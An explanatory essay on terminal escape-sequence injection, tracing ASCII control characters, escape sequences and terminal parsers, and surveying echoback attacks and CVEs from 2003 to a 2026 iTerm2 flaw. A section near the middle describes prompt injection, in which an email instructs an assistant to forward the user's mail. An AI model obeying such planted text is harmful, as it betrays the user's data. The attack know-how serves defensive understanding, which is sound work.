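# Terminal Escape-Sequence Injection, and Whether Escaping Can Protect Language-Model Prompts

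## How ASCII lets characters act as commands: NUL, escape and the Ctrl key

In terminal escape-sequence injection, an attacker puts certain unprinted characters into a file name, a log entry or a web page. When someone later views that text in a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands and read the results), the terminal executes those characters as instructions instead of showing them.

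The attack belongs to a larger family in which a program has to read text from a stranger and treats some of what it reads as commands. This can happen in a database when a customer's name is inserted into a query. It can also happen in a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, when a user asks it to summarise a web page that contains an instruction. *Untrusted text* is text that someone other than the user or the developer could have written, and the *receiver* is the program that reads the text and may treat part of it as commands.

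*Escaping* is a good defense against injection in terminals and databases. It rewrites characters that would act as commands so that the receiver treats them as data. Whether it could also protect a language model depends on how the receiver distinguishes commands from data. For a terminal, that distinction starts with ASCII, a code table from the 1960s.

### The seven-bit table

ASCII, the American Standard Code for Information Interchange, gives each character a seven-bit number from 0 to 127. *ASCII format for Network Interchange* (Cerf, 1969) contains a convenient copy of the code table. This memo proposed ASCII for traffic between the first computers on the network that became the internet. The internet's standards body made the memo a full Internet Standard in January 2015.

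The table has eight columns and sixteen rows. The top three bits of a character's number give its column and the bottom four give its row. Cerf's example is the letter K, in column 4 and row 11, so its bits are 100 1011 and its number is 4 × 16 + 11 = 75.

Columns 2 to 7 hold the space, the 94 printed signs and, in the last place, a character named DEL. Columns 0 and 1 hold 32 *control characters*, which are codes for actions rather than printed signs. BEL (7) rings a bell. Carriage return (13) moves the printing position back to the start of the line, and line feed (10) moves it down to the next. Four "device control" characters switch attached equipment on or off, and ENQ (5) is a request for the station at the other end to identify itself.

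ASCII distinguishes commands from text only by their numeric codes. If the top two bits of a character's seven-bit code are both zero, the character is a command. All other characters except DEL are printable. This is about the simplest possible *control grammar*, the fixed rule a receiver uses to tell commands from data. A program can apply it to any character without understanding the text.

### Why the commands travel with the text

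ASCII inherited this arrangement from the telegraph. Fischer's *The Evolution of Character Codes, 1874-1968* traces it to Émile Baudot, a French telegraph engineer who in 1876 adopted a code of five units per character. Five units allow only 32 combinations, too few for letters, digits and punctuation, so Baudot gave most combinations two meanings. He reserved two characters, the letter space and the figure space, to switch between them. After a figure space, the pattern for A meant 1. These switching characters were sent over the line like any others, but they changed how the printer interpreted the characters that followed.

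More commands followed as inventors tried to do without an operator at the receiving end. When Donald Murray demonstrated a printing telegraph in New York in 1901, critics complained that somebody had to turn a crank to make it print and push the carriage back by hand after each line. By 1905 Murray had added a "line" character that returned the carriage and advanced the paper. In Western Union's 1915 code, one character rang a bell, and two others, "city" and "thru", travelled in the same stream as the messages and switched the receiving equipment between printing a message and passing it on.

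Engineers call this *in-band signalling*, which means sending commands and data through the same channel. It avoids the need for a separate line for commands, but it means that anyone who can send text can also send commands.

The designers of ASCII kept the principle and made it more orderly. At a meeting in March 1962, the British engineer Hugh McGregor Ross proposed four groups of eight control characters: one for switching systems, one for page layout, one for separating pieces of information and one for terminals. Fischer points out that "plain text" rests on an agreement about "what symbols and actions correspond to what arbitrary arrangement of bits". That agreement included actions from the beginning, although people now speak of plain text as if it had none.

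### NUL and DEL: no holes and all holes

Two of the codes make sense only on paper tape. Each row across the tape holds one character, and a hole stands for a 1. A row without holes is the number 0, which ASCII names NUL. Crockford explains that such a row is empty tape, which the receiver should ignore. In Cerf's memo, NUL fills time and unused stretches of the medium.

DEL, number 127, is a row of tape with every hole punched. A punch can add holes but not remove them, so an operator can turn any other character into DEL. Natalie (2017) recalls in *ASCII and UNIX and Model 37 teletypes* that a button on the punch backed the tape up over a mistake, and the key marked RUBOUT then punched every hole in that row. Murray had used the same trick in 1905 by giving the all-holes pattern to a shift character that printed nothing. Because its pattern is all holes, DEL is at the far end of the table,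 away from the 32 control characters. According to Cerf's memo, DEL is not strictly a control character, presumably because it doesn't require the receiver to do anything.

The names were not always so settled. *Character Set* (Bemer and Buchholz, 1962), a chapter on the character code of IBM's Stretch computer, used "null" for the all-ones code on paper tape. Unlike a blank, which has a definite place on the line, a null has none, and a program should drop it from a record at the first opportunity.

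The programming language C later used NUL, the zero byte, to mark the end of a piece of text. C doesn't store the text's length, so a function that measures or copies the text reads until it reaches a NUL. Many other languages store the length as a separate number and treat a zero byte in the middle of the text as one more character.

Errors can arise when text passes between a program that stores its length and one that treats NUL as its end. Suppose a web application stores lengths, and a stranger sends it a file name with a NUL halfway through. The application checks the end of the whole name, finds a harmless file type and passes the name to a library written in C. The library stops reading at the NUL and opens a file with a shorter name and a different ending. Both programs follow their own rules correctly, but the application never checked the name that the library used. The usual fix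 is to refuse any name that contains a NUL. Any check on untrusted text can fail in the same way if the checker and the receiver read the text by different rules.

### The Ctrl key, in binary

Control characters have no symbol to print on a key, so people type them by holding Ctrl and pressing the key for an ordinary character. Ctrl clears the bit worth 64 in that character's number, which moves it four columns to the left in the table.

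| Keys | Character before | Bits before | Bits after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-C | C = 67 | 100 0011 | 000 0011 | 3 = ETX, "end of text" |
| Ctrl-[ | [ = 91 | 101 1011 | 001 1011 | 27 = ESC, "escape" |
| Ctrl-@ | @ = 64 | 100 0000 | 000 0000 | 0 = NUL |

Lowercase c is 99, or 110 0011, which also has the 32 bit set. Systems commonly clear that bit too, so Ctrl gives 3 with either C or c.

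The rule also explains the caret notation in manuals and on screens, where ^C stands for byte 3. According to Arch Linux's *termios(3type)*, the Linux terminal driver echoes a control character as a caret followed by the character whose code is 64 higher, so backspace (8) appears as ^H. DEL (127) appears as ^? because the question mark's code, 63, is 64 lower.

Subtracting 64 from a capital letter's ASCII code can also reveal errors in documentation. manpath.be's *TTY(4)*, the manual page for Berkeley's version of Unix, swaps two names, labelling ^Z as EM and ^Y as SUB. Z is 90, and 90 − 64 = 26, which is SUB. Y is 89, which gives 25, or EM.

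Some keys therefore become indistinguishable. Ctrl-[ and the Escape key both produce byte 27, and Ctrl-M produces the same byte as a carriage return. A program that receives only the byte cannot tell which key the user pressed, or whether a person pressed a key at all.

### Why Bemer wanted an escape character

The escape character, byte 27, came out of a dispute over character sets. In the 1950s each manufacturer had its own code, sometimes several. Bemer and Buchholz mention a six-bit IBM pattern, 001100, that could stand for an at sign, a minus or an apostrophe, depending on the equipment. NIST's *Some Evolving Conventions and Standards For Character Information* describes the situation by 1960 as "chaos". That year, the American Standards Association set up the committee that produced ASCII.

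Bob Bemer, then at IBM, saw that a single new code would not be enough. The hardware of the day left room for seven bits, as IEEE Computer Society's *Robert W. Bemer* explains, and a table of 128 characters could not hold Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic and Japanese along with the Latin alphabet. Bemer proposed a way to switch from that table to others instead of enlarging it. The list *Published Papers of Robert W. Bemer* (2021) dates the first disclosure of the idea to a two-page article from February 1960.

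Bemer and Buchholz explain that when the receiver meets the special character, the next character or group of characters identifies a new character set, and the receiver reads all later codes by that set. Another special character can switch it to a third set or back to the first. Baudot's figure space worked similarly but chose between only two fixed meanings, whereas the characters after an escape can name any number of character sets, including ones not yet invented.

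In *That Powerful ESCAPE Character*, Bemer says he had to work hard to get the escape character accepted. He reproduces a letter from Herbert Bright, who had pressed him for an explanation at the time. In it, Bright recalls coming to agree that no character set, however long, could meet every requirement. The committee took up the idea early, but the character's position changed. The draft of June 1961 put it at column 7, row 14 (number 126), and it was still there when ASCII became an official standard on 17 June 1963, as the table in Bemer's *Datamation* article of that August confirms. It moved to column 1, row 11 (number 27) only in May 1964, so Ctrl-[ would not have produced an escape under the first edition of ASCII.

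Cerf's memo defines the escape character as "a prefix affecting the interpretation of a limited number of contiguously following characters". The standard expressly left open which characters these were and what they should then mean. An *escape sequence* is the escape character and the characters after it, which a terminal reads together as one command. Equipment makers used these sequences for far more than alphabets. According to the IEEE Computer Society's biography, about 150 character sets had been registered by 1991, and the escape sequence also made cursor movement and colour possible on video screens. Bemer recalls that pressing the Escape key and then a capital A moved the cursor on the VT52, an early video terminal.

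In the plain ASCII table, a character's number determines whether it is a command. With escape sequences, a capital A may be a letter to print or the second half of a command, so the receiver has to keep track of what came before it. A filter that checks only the A would miss the command.

### Byte 3 and the Unix terminal driver

Commands also travel in the other direction, from the keyboard to the computer. On Unix and its descendants, a part of the operating system called the terminal driver checks what the user types for commands, such as Ctrl-C, before the input reaches the running program.

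1. The user holds Ctrl and presses C, and the terminal sends byte 3.
2. The driver compares the byte with a short list of special characters. In the current Unix standard, POSIX.1-2024, The Open Group requires this comparison for the interrupt, quit and suspend characters only while a setting named ISIG is on.
3. Byte 3 matches the entry for "interrupt". The driver discards the byte, so the program never reads it, and sends a signal named SIGINT to every process in the terminal's foreground group. The Open Group's *General Terminal Interface* (1997) lays down both steps.
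4. The signal normally ends the program, unless the program has arranged to ignore or handle it.

The number 3 means "interrupt" only by convention. ASCII named it "end of text", and Unix at first used another character to interrupt programs. The interrupt key is DEL in the manual page of May 1974, TUHS's *TTY(IV)* (1974), and it is still DEL in *TTY(4)*, the page for the Seventh Edition of Unix. Berkeley's driver used Ctrl-C. Linux now uses DEL by default to erase the last character. Byte 127, the code for DEL, has thus meant a row of holes to skip, an order to stop a program and an order to delete a letter. The receiver's control grammar determines what a byte means, so a defence has to follow the grammar of the actual receiver. Cerf's memo gives an earlier example involving two computers, in which the Stanford Research Institute ended a line with a full stop and UCLA used a carriage return.

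Sometimes a user wants to type byte 3 as data, for instance to search a file for it. Berkeley's driver added a "literal next" character for this, normally Ctrl-V (byte 22), which removes the special meaning of the character that follows. GNU's *Other Special Characters* states that this applies even to a character that would otherwise raise a signal. If the user types Ctrl-V and then Ctrl-C, the program receives an ordinary byte 3 and keeps running.

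The Seventh Edition had an older version of the same mechanism. The # key erased the last character and the @ key erased the whole line, so users had to type a backslash before a literal @. The driver then removed the backslash and kept the @.

### Escaping and delimiting

The word "escape" now has two nearly opposite uses, and Bemer admits to "a world of confusion" around it. His escape character gives ordinary characters a special meaning, while escaping as a defence removes the special meaning from characters that have one, as Ctrl-V does. In both cases, a prefix character changes how the receiver reads the next one. The backslash in C has both uses, since it turns a t into a tab and lets a quotation mark stand inside quoted text.

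A little-known feature of the terminal driver is an example of complete escaping. With certain settings on, the driver marks each byte that was damaged on the line by passing it to the program as three bytes: 255, 0 and the byte as it arrived. The program could mistake an undamaged 255 for the start of a marker, so the driver passes each one on as two 255s. (This problem does not arise if the driver strips input to seven bits.) When the program reads a 255, it checks the next byte. A 0 means that a damaged byte follows, and a second 255 means that a single undamaged 255 arrived. No sequence of bytes from the line can forge a marker, because the driver doubles every undamaged 255 and the program always applies the same rule.

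*Delimiting* is a weaker measure that marks where untrusted text begins and ends without changing the text itself. ASCII has characters for this too. In Cerf's memo, STX (2) comes before a text that the network should carry whole to its destination, and ETX (3) ends it. If the text contains an ETX of its own, a receiver that follows the rule literally will end the text there and read the rest as something else. Delimiting is therefore safe only if the sender cannot produce the closing mark, or if someone escapes that mark wherever it occurs in the text.

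Unix programmers also had to guard against control characters in output sent to the terminal. Some terminals hung up the telephone line when they received EOT (4), "end of transmission", so displaying a file that contained that byte could disconnect the reader. The Seventh Edition's terminal driver therefore didn't send EOT except in "raw" mode, where it passed everything through. This is filtering rather than escaping, because the reader can't tell that the byte was in the file.

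### From characters to prompts

A language model also takes commands and data through one channel, but software first cuts the text into *tokens*, numbered pieces that may each be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model receives the sequence of numbers and produces more tokens in reply.

The *prompt* is everything the model receives before it starts to answer. It usually contains the developer's instructions and the user's request, and often documents, emails or web pages that the application has fetched. All of it arrives as one sequence of tokens.

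*Prompt injection* is untrusted text that a language model follows as an instruction. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's other mail to a stranger. The injection succeeds if the assistant forwards the mail.

The sender of that email needs only a sentence in ordinary English, not a control character. Chat systems do reserve a few tokens to mark who is speaking, and software can keep untrusted text from producing them. But a model has no table that separates tokens that are orders from tokens that are data. It has learned from examples which sentences to act on, and the same sentence can be a legitimate request in the user's message and an attack in an email. The terminal driver could protect the number 255 by doubling it because only that number began a warning, but nobody can list all the English text that a model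 might treat as an order.

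## How a terminal tells commands from text

A terminal separates commands from data by a fixed rule, and protecting one requires knowing exactly which bytes it interprets as commands. A published standard contains most of the rule. The behavior of the VT100, a terminal from the 1970s, settled cases the standard left open, and programmers have been adding commands ever since.

### From private codes to a standard

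The escape character let manufacturers add commands without agreeing on what the commands should be. In the early 1970s manufacturers designed each terminal for one company's computers and invented their own sequences for features such as erasing the screen. Bill Hedberg of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) described this in a 1994 newsgroup post, preserved in the archive *General discussion on control sequences*.

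To move the cursor to line 4, column 10, a program sent a TeleVideo terminal an escape character followed by `=#)`, as William Leary explains in the same archive, while DEC's VT52 needed an escape character followed by `Y#)`. Both terminals encoded each coordinate as a single character, counting up from the space, but they used different characters for the command itself, so a program written for one didn't work on the other.

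ECMA, an association of European computer manufacturers, issued a common set of commands as its standard ECMA-48 in September 1976. The foreword to the second edition (ECMA, 1979), which ECMA accepted in June 1979, describes close cooperation with the coding committee of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A month later ANSI approved its own standard, X3.64, published as *Additional Controls for Use with American National Standard Code for Information Interchange* (1979). Under both standards, the program sends the escape character and then `[4;10H`, with the coordinates in decimal digits.

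ANSI has since withdrawn X3.64, but ECMA-48's international counterpart, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Control functions for coded character sets* (1992), is still in force. A review confirmed it in August 2020.

The standard did not make terminals interchangeable. Its stated aim was "to facilitate data interchange, not to standardize equipment", and ANSI did not expect any device to implement all of it. DEC's *VT102 User Guide* warns that "compliance with ANSI does not mean compatibility between devices". Compliance means only that the same sequence triggers a standard function on every compliant device that offers it.

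Programmers therefore needed a specific terminal to write for, and most chose the VT100. DEC built it to a 1977 version of X3.64 and added a mode that imitated the VT52, so customers could keep their old software. The VT100 and its successors sold better than any other terminals built to the standard. A *terminal emulator*, a program that imitates a hardware text terminal in a window, nearly always imitates this family. David Leadbeater, who audited emulators in 2022 and 2023 and published the results on dgl.cx, calls DEC's range the de facto standard.

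*XTerm Control Sequences* (Moy, Gildea and Dickey, 2026), the manual for the classic Unix emulator xterm, is the best-known list of what an emulator accepts. It uses "VT100" for DEC terminals spanning about twenty years, and is still updated.

### The families of sequence

| Family | Opens with | Closes with | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple escape sequence | 27 | a byte from 48 to 126 | save the cursor position, choose a character set, reset |
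| Control sequence | 27 91, or ESC [ | a byte from 64 to 126 | move the cursor, erase, set colours |
| Operating system command | 27 93, or ESC ] | 27 92, or ESC \ | set the window title, use the clipboard, make links |
| Device control string | 27 80, or ESC P | 27 92, or ESC \ | program function keys, draw graphics, ask about settings |

Most everyday terminal commands are control sequences. A control sequence starts with the characters ESC and [, followed by optional parameter bytes (48 to 63, which include the digits and the semicolon), optional "intermediate" bytes (32 to 47), and one final byte that identifies the function. As the final byte, H moves the cursor to a given position, J erases part of the screen, and m changes how text looks.

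Operating system commands and device control strings carry longer text, such as a title, so a letter cannot mark their end. They end with the byte pair 27 92, the "string terminator". Most emulators also let byte 7, the bell, end an operating system command, although the standard does not include this. X3.64 defines how these strings begin and end but not what they contain. By convention, an operating system command starts with a number that selects the function. For example, number 8 turns text into a link, and number 52 reads or writes the clipboard.

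A device control string on DEC's later terminals can store text in a function key, and the terminal sends that text when the user presses the key. The text is encoded as hexadecimal digits, so it cannot contain the string's terminator by accident.

Programmers often forget the terminator, and the terminal then treats the output that follows as part of the string and doesn't display it. Moy and colleagues describe two xterm settings that help with this problem. One ignores certain Linux console colour commands, which have no terminator, and the other ends a string at a common control character such as a carriage return.

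### Five bytes through the parser

A terminal's parser applies these rules. It is a *state machine*, meaning that it is always in one of a few states, and its current state and the next byte together determine what it does. Paul Williams, an expert on DEC's terminals, worked out a machine with fourteen states for them, and the parser in Ghostty, a recent emulator, implements it directly. A byte has 256 possible values, so a table of 14 × 256 = 3,584 entries covers every case.

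The bytes 27 91 51 49 109 ask for red text. The parser starts in the "ground" state, in which it prints ordinary characters.

| Byte | Character | What the parser does | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | ESC | starts a new sequence | escape |
| 91 | [ | recognises a control sequence | control sequence entry |
| 51 | 3 | stores the digit | control sequence parameters |
| 49 | 1 | adds the digit, making 31 | control sequence parameters |
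| 109 | m | carries out function m with parameter 31 | ground |

The sequence prints nothing, but the text after it appears in red until another `m` sequence changes the color. Without the 27 byte, the parser would have stayed in the ground state and printed `[31m` as text.

On a real VT100 the text would not turn red. DEC's *VT100 User Guide* lists only bold, underline, blink, reverse and "off" for this function, and the terminal ignores every other number. It still reads all five bytes as a command and prints none of them. Because the grammar is separate from the list of functions, a terminal can skip a well-formed command that it does not support.

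A small error in the grammar can make a program print part of a command as text. In 1994 Erik Green advised other programmers to read from the opening pair up to the first byte between 48 and 126, which is the range for closing a simple escape sequence. The correct range for a control sequence starts at 64. The digits fall within Green's range, so a program that followed his advice would end the red-text command at the 3 and print `1m`.

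A terminal abandons an unfinished sequence if it receives CAN (24), SUB (26) or another escape. On CAN or SUB, the VT100 also displays an error character. An escape starts a new sequence.

Nothing else in the grammar closes an unfinished sequence. The end of a file doesn't close it either, because the terminal receives only a stream of bytes, with no indication of which file or program they came from. If a file ends after the bytes 27 91 51 and the next program prints "hello", the parser takes the h as the sequence's final byte and the terminal displays "ello".

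### Eight-bit codes and UTF-8

ASCII uses only seven of the eight bits in a byte, and the standard assigned some of the remaining codes to 32 more control characters, numbered 128 to 159, called the C1 set. Each has the same meaning as an escape followed by the character 64 places lower. Byte 155, for example, is equivalent to an escape followed by [, which is character 91, so it can open a control sequence by itself. Byte 157 opens an operating system command, 144 opens a device control string, and 156 closes either kind of string. The VT100 accepted only the seven-bit forms. DEC's terminals from the VT200 series onward accepted both, unless set to behave like a VT100.

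These codes conflict with UTF-8, the usual way of storing text today. UTF-8 uses two to four bytes for each character outside ASCII, and every byte after the first lies between 128 and 191, a range that includes the whole C1 set. For example, the Polish letter ś is encoded as the bytes 197 and 155. A terminal that decodes UTF-8 prints the letter, but an older eight-bit terminal would print Å for the 197 and treat the 155 as the start of a command.

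Unicode creates a further ambiguity by giving the C1 controls character numbers of their own. UTF-8 writes number 155 as the two bytes 194 155, and terminals differ on whether they obey the control after decoding those bytes. According to Moy and colleagues, xterm does not obey it, because it looks for controls only once, before it decodes the text. Leadbeater found that Kitty, WezTerm and the emulators built on the VTE library did accept such controls by default. The parser library in Google's Fuchsia operating system avoids this ambiguity by supporting only the seven-bit codes.

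A filter that looks only for byte 27 catches every escape sequence on a terminal that accepts only the seven-bit forms. On a terminal that also obeys the C1 codes, a sender can open any control sequence, operating system command or device control string without that byte. Inside a control sequence, an eight-bit terminal may also treat bytes from 160 to 255 as if they were 128 lower, so a sender can disguise the rest of the sequence too, for example by sending 237 instead of 109, the letter m.

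### Commands that only some terminals know

The standard reserves some control sequences, called private sequences, for manufacturers to define. A control sequence is private if its parameters begin with `<`, `=`, `>` or `?`, or if its final byte is between 112 and 126. DEC used the final byte q (113) to switch on four small lamps on the VT100's keyboard. Other terminals can skip such a command because they can identify its end from its form.

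Emulators' authors have gone much further, especially with operating system commands, whose contents the standard never defined:

- ConEmu, an emulator for Windows, introduced a command that tells the terminal which folder the user is working in. Microsoft's Windows Terminal later adopted it.
- Apple's Terminal has a different command for the same purpose, which gives the folder as a web-style address.
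- rxvt-unicode accepted a command for setting the window's background, written in a small configuration language of its own.
- xterm extended a standard function. The sequence for erasing the screen takes a parameter from 0 to 2, and xterm added 3, which erases the lines that have scrolled off the top.

Any list of functions will therefore soon be incomplete. The grammar changes far less, so a defence that identifies commands by how they begin will last longer than one that identifies them by what they do.

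Some commands change how the terminal interprets later bytes. For example, one private sequence switches a VT100 into VT52 mode, in which it recognises only the VT52's commands. In that mode, an escape followed by A moves the cursor up, and the bracketed form (escape, [, A) no longer works. A program may therefore need to know which mode earlier output left the terminal in to predict what a byte will do.

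### Errors that the standard leaves open

X3.64 describes correct sequences in detail but does not specify how to handle malformed ones. ANSI calls a control character inside an escape sequence "an error condition whose recovery is not specified". A terminal still has to handle the byte, and DEC chose a rule for its own machines. According to DEC's *ANSI Definitions and Notation*, an appendix to the VT100's manual, the terminal executes the control character immediately and then continues the sequence. The exceptions are ESC, CAN and SUB, which cancel the sequence.

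The red-text sequence still works on an emulator that follows DEC's rule if a line feed (10) comes between the 3 and the 1. The cursor moves down a line, and the text after the sequence turns red.

The rule was needed because the VT100 and the computer used two control characters, XOFF (19) and XON (17), to pause and resume each other's transmissions. Either character could arrive in the middle of a command, and it had to take effect without disrupting the command.

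*Terminal Emulation*, a page of advice for people who write emulators, notes that DEC never published the terminal's behaviour for every input in every state, and recommends having the real machine to check against. Many authors had neither the machine nor DEC's manuals. In 2000 Tim Shoppa reported that one company had refused to support a sequence because it wasn't "in the table we pulled off the net". Williams's state machine filled much of the gap in DEC's documentation, and another emulator, foot, also refers to it in its source file *vt.c*.

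Terminals still differ in how they handle malformed sequences. After a misplaced parameter, DEC's terminals read on to the final byte and discard the whole sequence, but a parser that returns to the ground state at the bad byte prints the remainder as text. A program that checks text using one of these rules can give the wrong result for a terminal that uses the other, much as the web application and the C library treated the same file name as ending in different places.

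### Questions and answers in one stream

A program can also use commands to request information from the terminal. To find the size of the screen, for example, it can move the cursor very far down and to the right, then request the cursor's position. A VT100's cursor stops at the margins, so the terminal reports the position of the bottom-right corner, which gives the screen's size.

1. The program sends 27 91 54 110, or ESC [ 6 n, which requests the cursor's position.
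2. If the cursor is on line 4, column 10, the terminal sends back 27 91 52 59 49 48 82, or ESC [ 4 ; 10 R.
3. The program reads those bytes from its normal input, where it also reads what the user types.

The terminal has only one channel to the computer, so its reply to a program's query travels the same way as keystrokes. Such a reply, called *echoback*, arrives as if the user had typed it. The program can recognise a reply only by its form, which resembles typing because special keys send sequences too. The up arrow on a VT100 normally sends the bytes 27 91 65, which would move the cursor up if the computer sent them back.

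If a program queries the terminal but stops before the reply arrives, the next program to read the input receives the reply. That program is often the shell, which runs the commands a user types, so attackers take an interest in these replies.

The VT100 also replied to several other requests. ENQ (5) made it send an "answerback" message that its owner had stored, and other sequences made it report its model, condition and line speed. If a program had allowed it, the terminal could also report its line settings without a request when the user left the set-up screen. It sent XOFF automatically whenever 32 characters were waiting in its 64-character buffer. Pressing Ctrl-S sent the same byte, so the computer couldn't tell whether it came from the user or from the terminal itself.

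Emulators have added many more queries, for colours, fonts, window titles and the contents of the clipboard. The VT100's reports were mostly numbers in a fixed layout, but a title or a font name is free text, and an earlier sequence may have set it. As a precaution, xterm encodes some of its replies. When a program requests one of xterm's settings, Moy and colleagues explain, the emulator writes the name and value in hexadecimal, two digits for each character, so that part of the reply cannot include a control character.

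## What happens when untrusted text reaches a terminal

Untrusted text can harm a terminal's user only if a program writes it to the terminal with its control characters intact and the terminal does something harmful when it reads them. G-Research's *The Terminal Escapes* (2023), the shorter account of David Leadbeater's audit, notes that an attacker can combine nearly any careless program with nearly any vulnerable terminal.

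The audit found ten flaws that could let an attacker run code on the viewer's computer, all listed in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Leadbeater sorted the failures by what goes wrong. A terminal may carry out a legitimate command that misleads the user, send a reply that the shell runs, pass text unescaped to another program, mishandle its own memory, or stop responding.

### Features that work as designed

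An attacker can hide text without using an escape sequence. Backspace (8) moves the cursor one place left, and the next character overwrites whatever was there. Leadbeater wrote a short script that appears on the screen as a command to print "good", but prints "evil" when run. The terminal acts on the backspaces, while the shell treats them as part of a comment. The page viewer `less`, which git uses by default to show changes, also acts on backspaces, so the same trick can deceive someone reviewing code.

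The terminal is working correctly here. Leadbeater considers this a vulnerability in the program that printed the text if users could reasonably expect that program to escape it. It isn't always obvious whether they could. For example, the download tool `curl` writes most of what it fetches straight to the terminal. It checks for binary data, but only by looking for NUL bytes, and its developers never meant the check as a security measure.

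Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, is a clearer case. Administrators manage it with a command-line tool, `kubectl`, which displays text that other people have written. *Don't Trust This Title* (Gerzi, 2022) describes how an ordinary user of OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, could put control characters in a project's display name. When someone else listed the projects, the terminal executed those characters, which let Gerzi replace the project's details on the screen with invented ones. Red Hat confirmed the flaw and pointed out that every free-text field in OpenShift and Kubernetes had it. The tool rejected the characters in requests written in the YAML data format but accepted them in JSON, another format.

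The Kubernetes security team at first treated this as an ordinary bug, and it stayed open after it received a CVE number (CVE-2021-25743) in November 2021. Leadbeater then found that an attacker didn't need access to Kubernetes' control interface. A program running in a container can leave a message when it ends, and `kubectl describe` prints that message for the administrator. He fixed `kubectl` himself in version 1.26.

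Features can also leak information while working as designed. xterm can send the clipboard's contents to a program, so a compromised server could watch the clipboard of anyone logged in to it. Debian, Red Hat and OpenBSD ship xterm with this feature turned off. In Apple's Terminal, the URL of the current folder can include a machine's name, which the terminal looks up on the internet to check whether the machine is the local one. An attacker who runs the server that answers the lookup can therefore learn when somebody views a particular log entry.

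### Echoback from 2003 to 2022

The most serious attacks use echoback, the terminal's replies to queries. HD Moore described the best-known version in Digital Defense's *Terminal Emulator Security Issues* (2003). It relied on two ordinary features, one that sets the window's title and one that reports it.

1. The untrusted text sets the title to a shell command.
2. It then requests the title, and the terminal delivers the command to the shell's input line.
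3. Further sequences restore the old title and make the command invisible.
4. The text displays a message asking the user to press Enter. If the user does so, the shell runs the command.

The attacker needed the user's help because most emulators didn't allow a carriage return in a title. Moore confirmed the attack on xterm, rxvt, Eterm, PuTTY and several others, although he found no way to hide the command in PuTTY. (The paper lists another emulator, aterm, as both vulnerable and safe.) He wrote that people had known of such attacks for more than ten years. The terminals that weren't vulnerable, such as KDE's Konsole, mostly had fewer features.

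Nearly all emulators then turned title reporting off by default. VTE, the library behind many Linux emulators, kept replying, but always with the same made-up title. Chazelas (2015), in *Terminal escape sequences*, reproduces the code, including a comment that the real title "should NEVER be reported".

The second famous flaw didn't require the user to press Enter. A program can query one of a terminal's settings with a status request called DECRQSS. If the request was invalid, xterm included the request's text in its reply, including any line feeds. The shell treats a line feed as the end of a command, so a command between two line feeds ran as soon as someone displayed the file. NVD's *CVE-2008-2383 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, links the flaw to the ones from 2003. Gentoo's *xterm* (2009) credits Paul Szabo with discovering the flaw and lists xterm 239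 as the first safe version.

DEC's terminals never behaved this way. Their manuals specify no such reply to an invalid request, and Leadbeater confirmed that a real VT520 returned none of the sender's text. xterm's developers fixed the program in time for version 239 but left the faulty reply in its documentation until 2023. Several programmers who followed that documentation reproduced the flaw.

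| Emulator or library | What an attacker could make it send back in 2022 | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| iTerm2 | almost anything, including control characters | CVE-2022-45872, fixed in 3.4.18 |
| mintty | anything | CVE-2022-47583, fixed in 3.6.3 |
| SwiftTerm | anything | CVE-2022-23465 |
| zutty | text up to a limited length | CVE-2022-41138, found by Carter Sande |
| Kitty | printable characters only | fixed, no CVE |
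| libvterm | about three characters | no CVE |

In Leadbeater's terms, an attacker has a "full echoback" if they control the terminal's whole reply, including line breaks and Ctrl-C, and a "limited echoback" if control characters can't get through. With a limited echoback, the attacker usually still needs the user to press Enter. The 2003 attack worked unchanged on WezTerm in 2022 because title reporting was on by default. It gave only a limited echoback, since WezTerm follows the VT100's parsing rules and drops control characters from the title. ConEmu kept them, so title reporting there gave a full echoback.

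Full echoback allows an attack over the network. Developers often start Python's built-in web server in a terminal, where it prints a line for each request. The server did not escape control characters in those lines, so when Leadbeater sent a request containing some, a vulnerable iTerm2 echoed back a Ctrl-C. This stopped the server and returned the developer to the shell, which then ran the rest of the echoed text as commands without the developer touching the keyboard.

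An attacker can sometimes run a program without controlling the terminal's reply. When a program requests a colour, many terminals reply with numbers separated by slashes, and a shell treats a word containing a slash as the path of a program to run. An attacker who can create files on the machine can put a program at that path. Leadbeater demonstrated this with a file name containing control characters, which OpenBSD's shell printed when it listed possible completions. The user still had to press Enter, but the attack disabled Ctrl-C, so Enter seemed to be the only key that worked. OpenBSD 7.4 escapes those characters.

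### iTerm2 in 2026

iTerm2, a popular emulator for macOS, has had to close this kind of hole again and again. iTerm2's *Security updates for 3.4 and 3.5 beta* (2023) announced fixes for control sequences whose replies could make the emulator issue commands. The next year, Leadbeater (2024), in *iTerm2 3.5.x title reporting bug*, reported that versions 3.5.0 and 3.5.1 ignored the user's preference and always had title reporting on. Version 3.5.2 corrected this.

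In 2026 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found a more elaborate flaw in iTerm2's feature for working on remote machines over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. iTerm2 starts a helper script on the remote machine and exchanges escape sequences with it through the same channel as the rest of the session. Nguyen (2026) explains in *"cat readme.txt" is not safe in iTerm2* how a text file could impersonate that script. `cat` is the standard Unix command for displaying a file.

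1. The file contains a sequence that announces a helper script. iTerm2 accepts it without checking that a real remote session exists.
2. iTerm2 begins its normal routine and asks the script which shell the remote machine uses and whether it has Python. The file already contains suitable answers.
3. iTerm2 composes a command for the script, encodes it in base64 (a way of writing data in letters, digits and a few signs) and sends it. There is no script to receive it, so the text goes to the shell on the user's own computer.
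4. The shell tries to run each piece of the encoded text. Most pieces fail, but the attacker has arranged for the last one to match the path of a program supplied along with the file, and the shell runs that program.

iTerm2 produces the questions itself. They are never in the file, and the attacker only has to predict them. Leadbeater's attack on OpenBSD's shell also used a predictable reply, which became dangerous because the attacker could choose what the shell would find at a certain path.

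The last step limits the danger. NVD's *CVE-2026-41253 Detail* (2026) lists iTerm2 through version 3.6.9 as vulnerable, but only if the malicious program is in the folder from which the user displays the file. Someone who unpacked an archive and read its readme from the unpacked folder would meet that condition. A greeting from a hostile server could also carry the forged sequences, but it could not by itself put the program in that folder. NVD's entry calls the problem "hypothetical in-band signaling abuse", although the attack has a working demonstration.

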